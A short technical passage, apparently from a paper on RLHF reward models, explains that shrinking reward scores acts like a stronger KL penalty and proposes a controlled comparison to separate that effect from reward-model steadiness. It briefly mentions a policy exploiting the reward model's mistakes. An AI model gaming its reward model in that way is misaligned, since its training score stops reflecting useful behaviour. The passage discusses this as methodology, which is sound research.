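Shrinkage matters most in RLHF with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Halving every score changes the best policy in the same way as doubling $\beta$, the weight of the penalty. The policy then stays closer to the reference model, which may improve its answers by giving it less opportunity to exploit the reward model's mistakes. A developer could get the same benefit from the standard reward model by raising $\beta$.

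The best-of-N tests avoid this problem because they depend only on the order of the scores, but for the same reason they can't show whether steadier confidence helps in RLHF. A fair RLHF test would train one policy with the steadier reward model, one with the standard model, and one with a copy of the standard model whose scores have been scaled down to match the steadier model's typical margin. An improvement over the standard model can be attributed to steadiness only if the policy trained with the steadier model also beats the one trained with the scaled-down copy.
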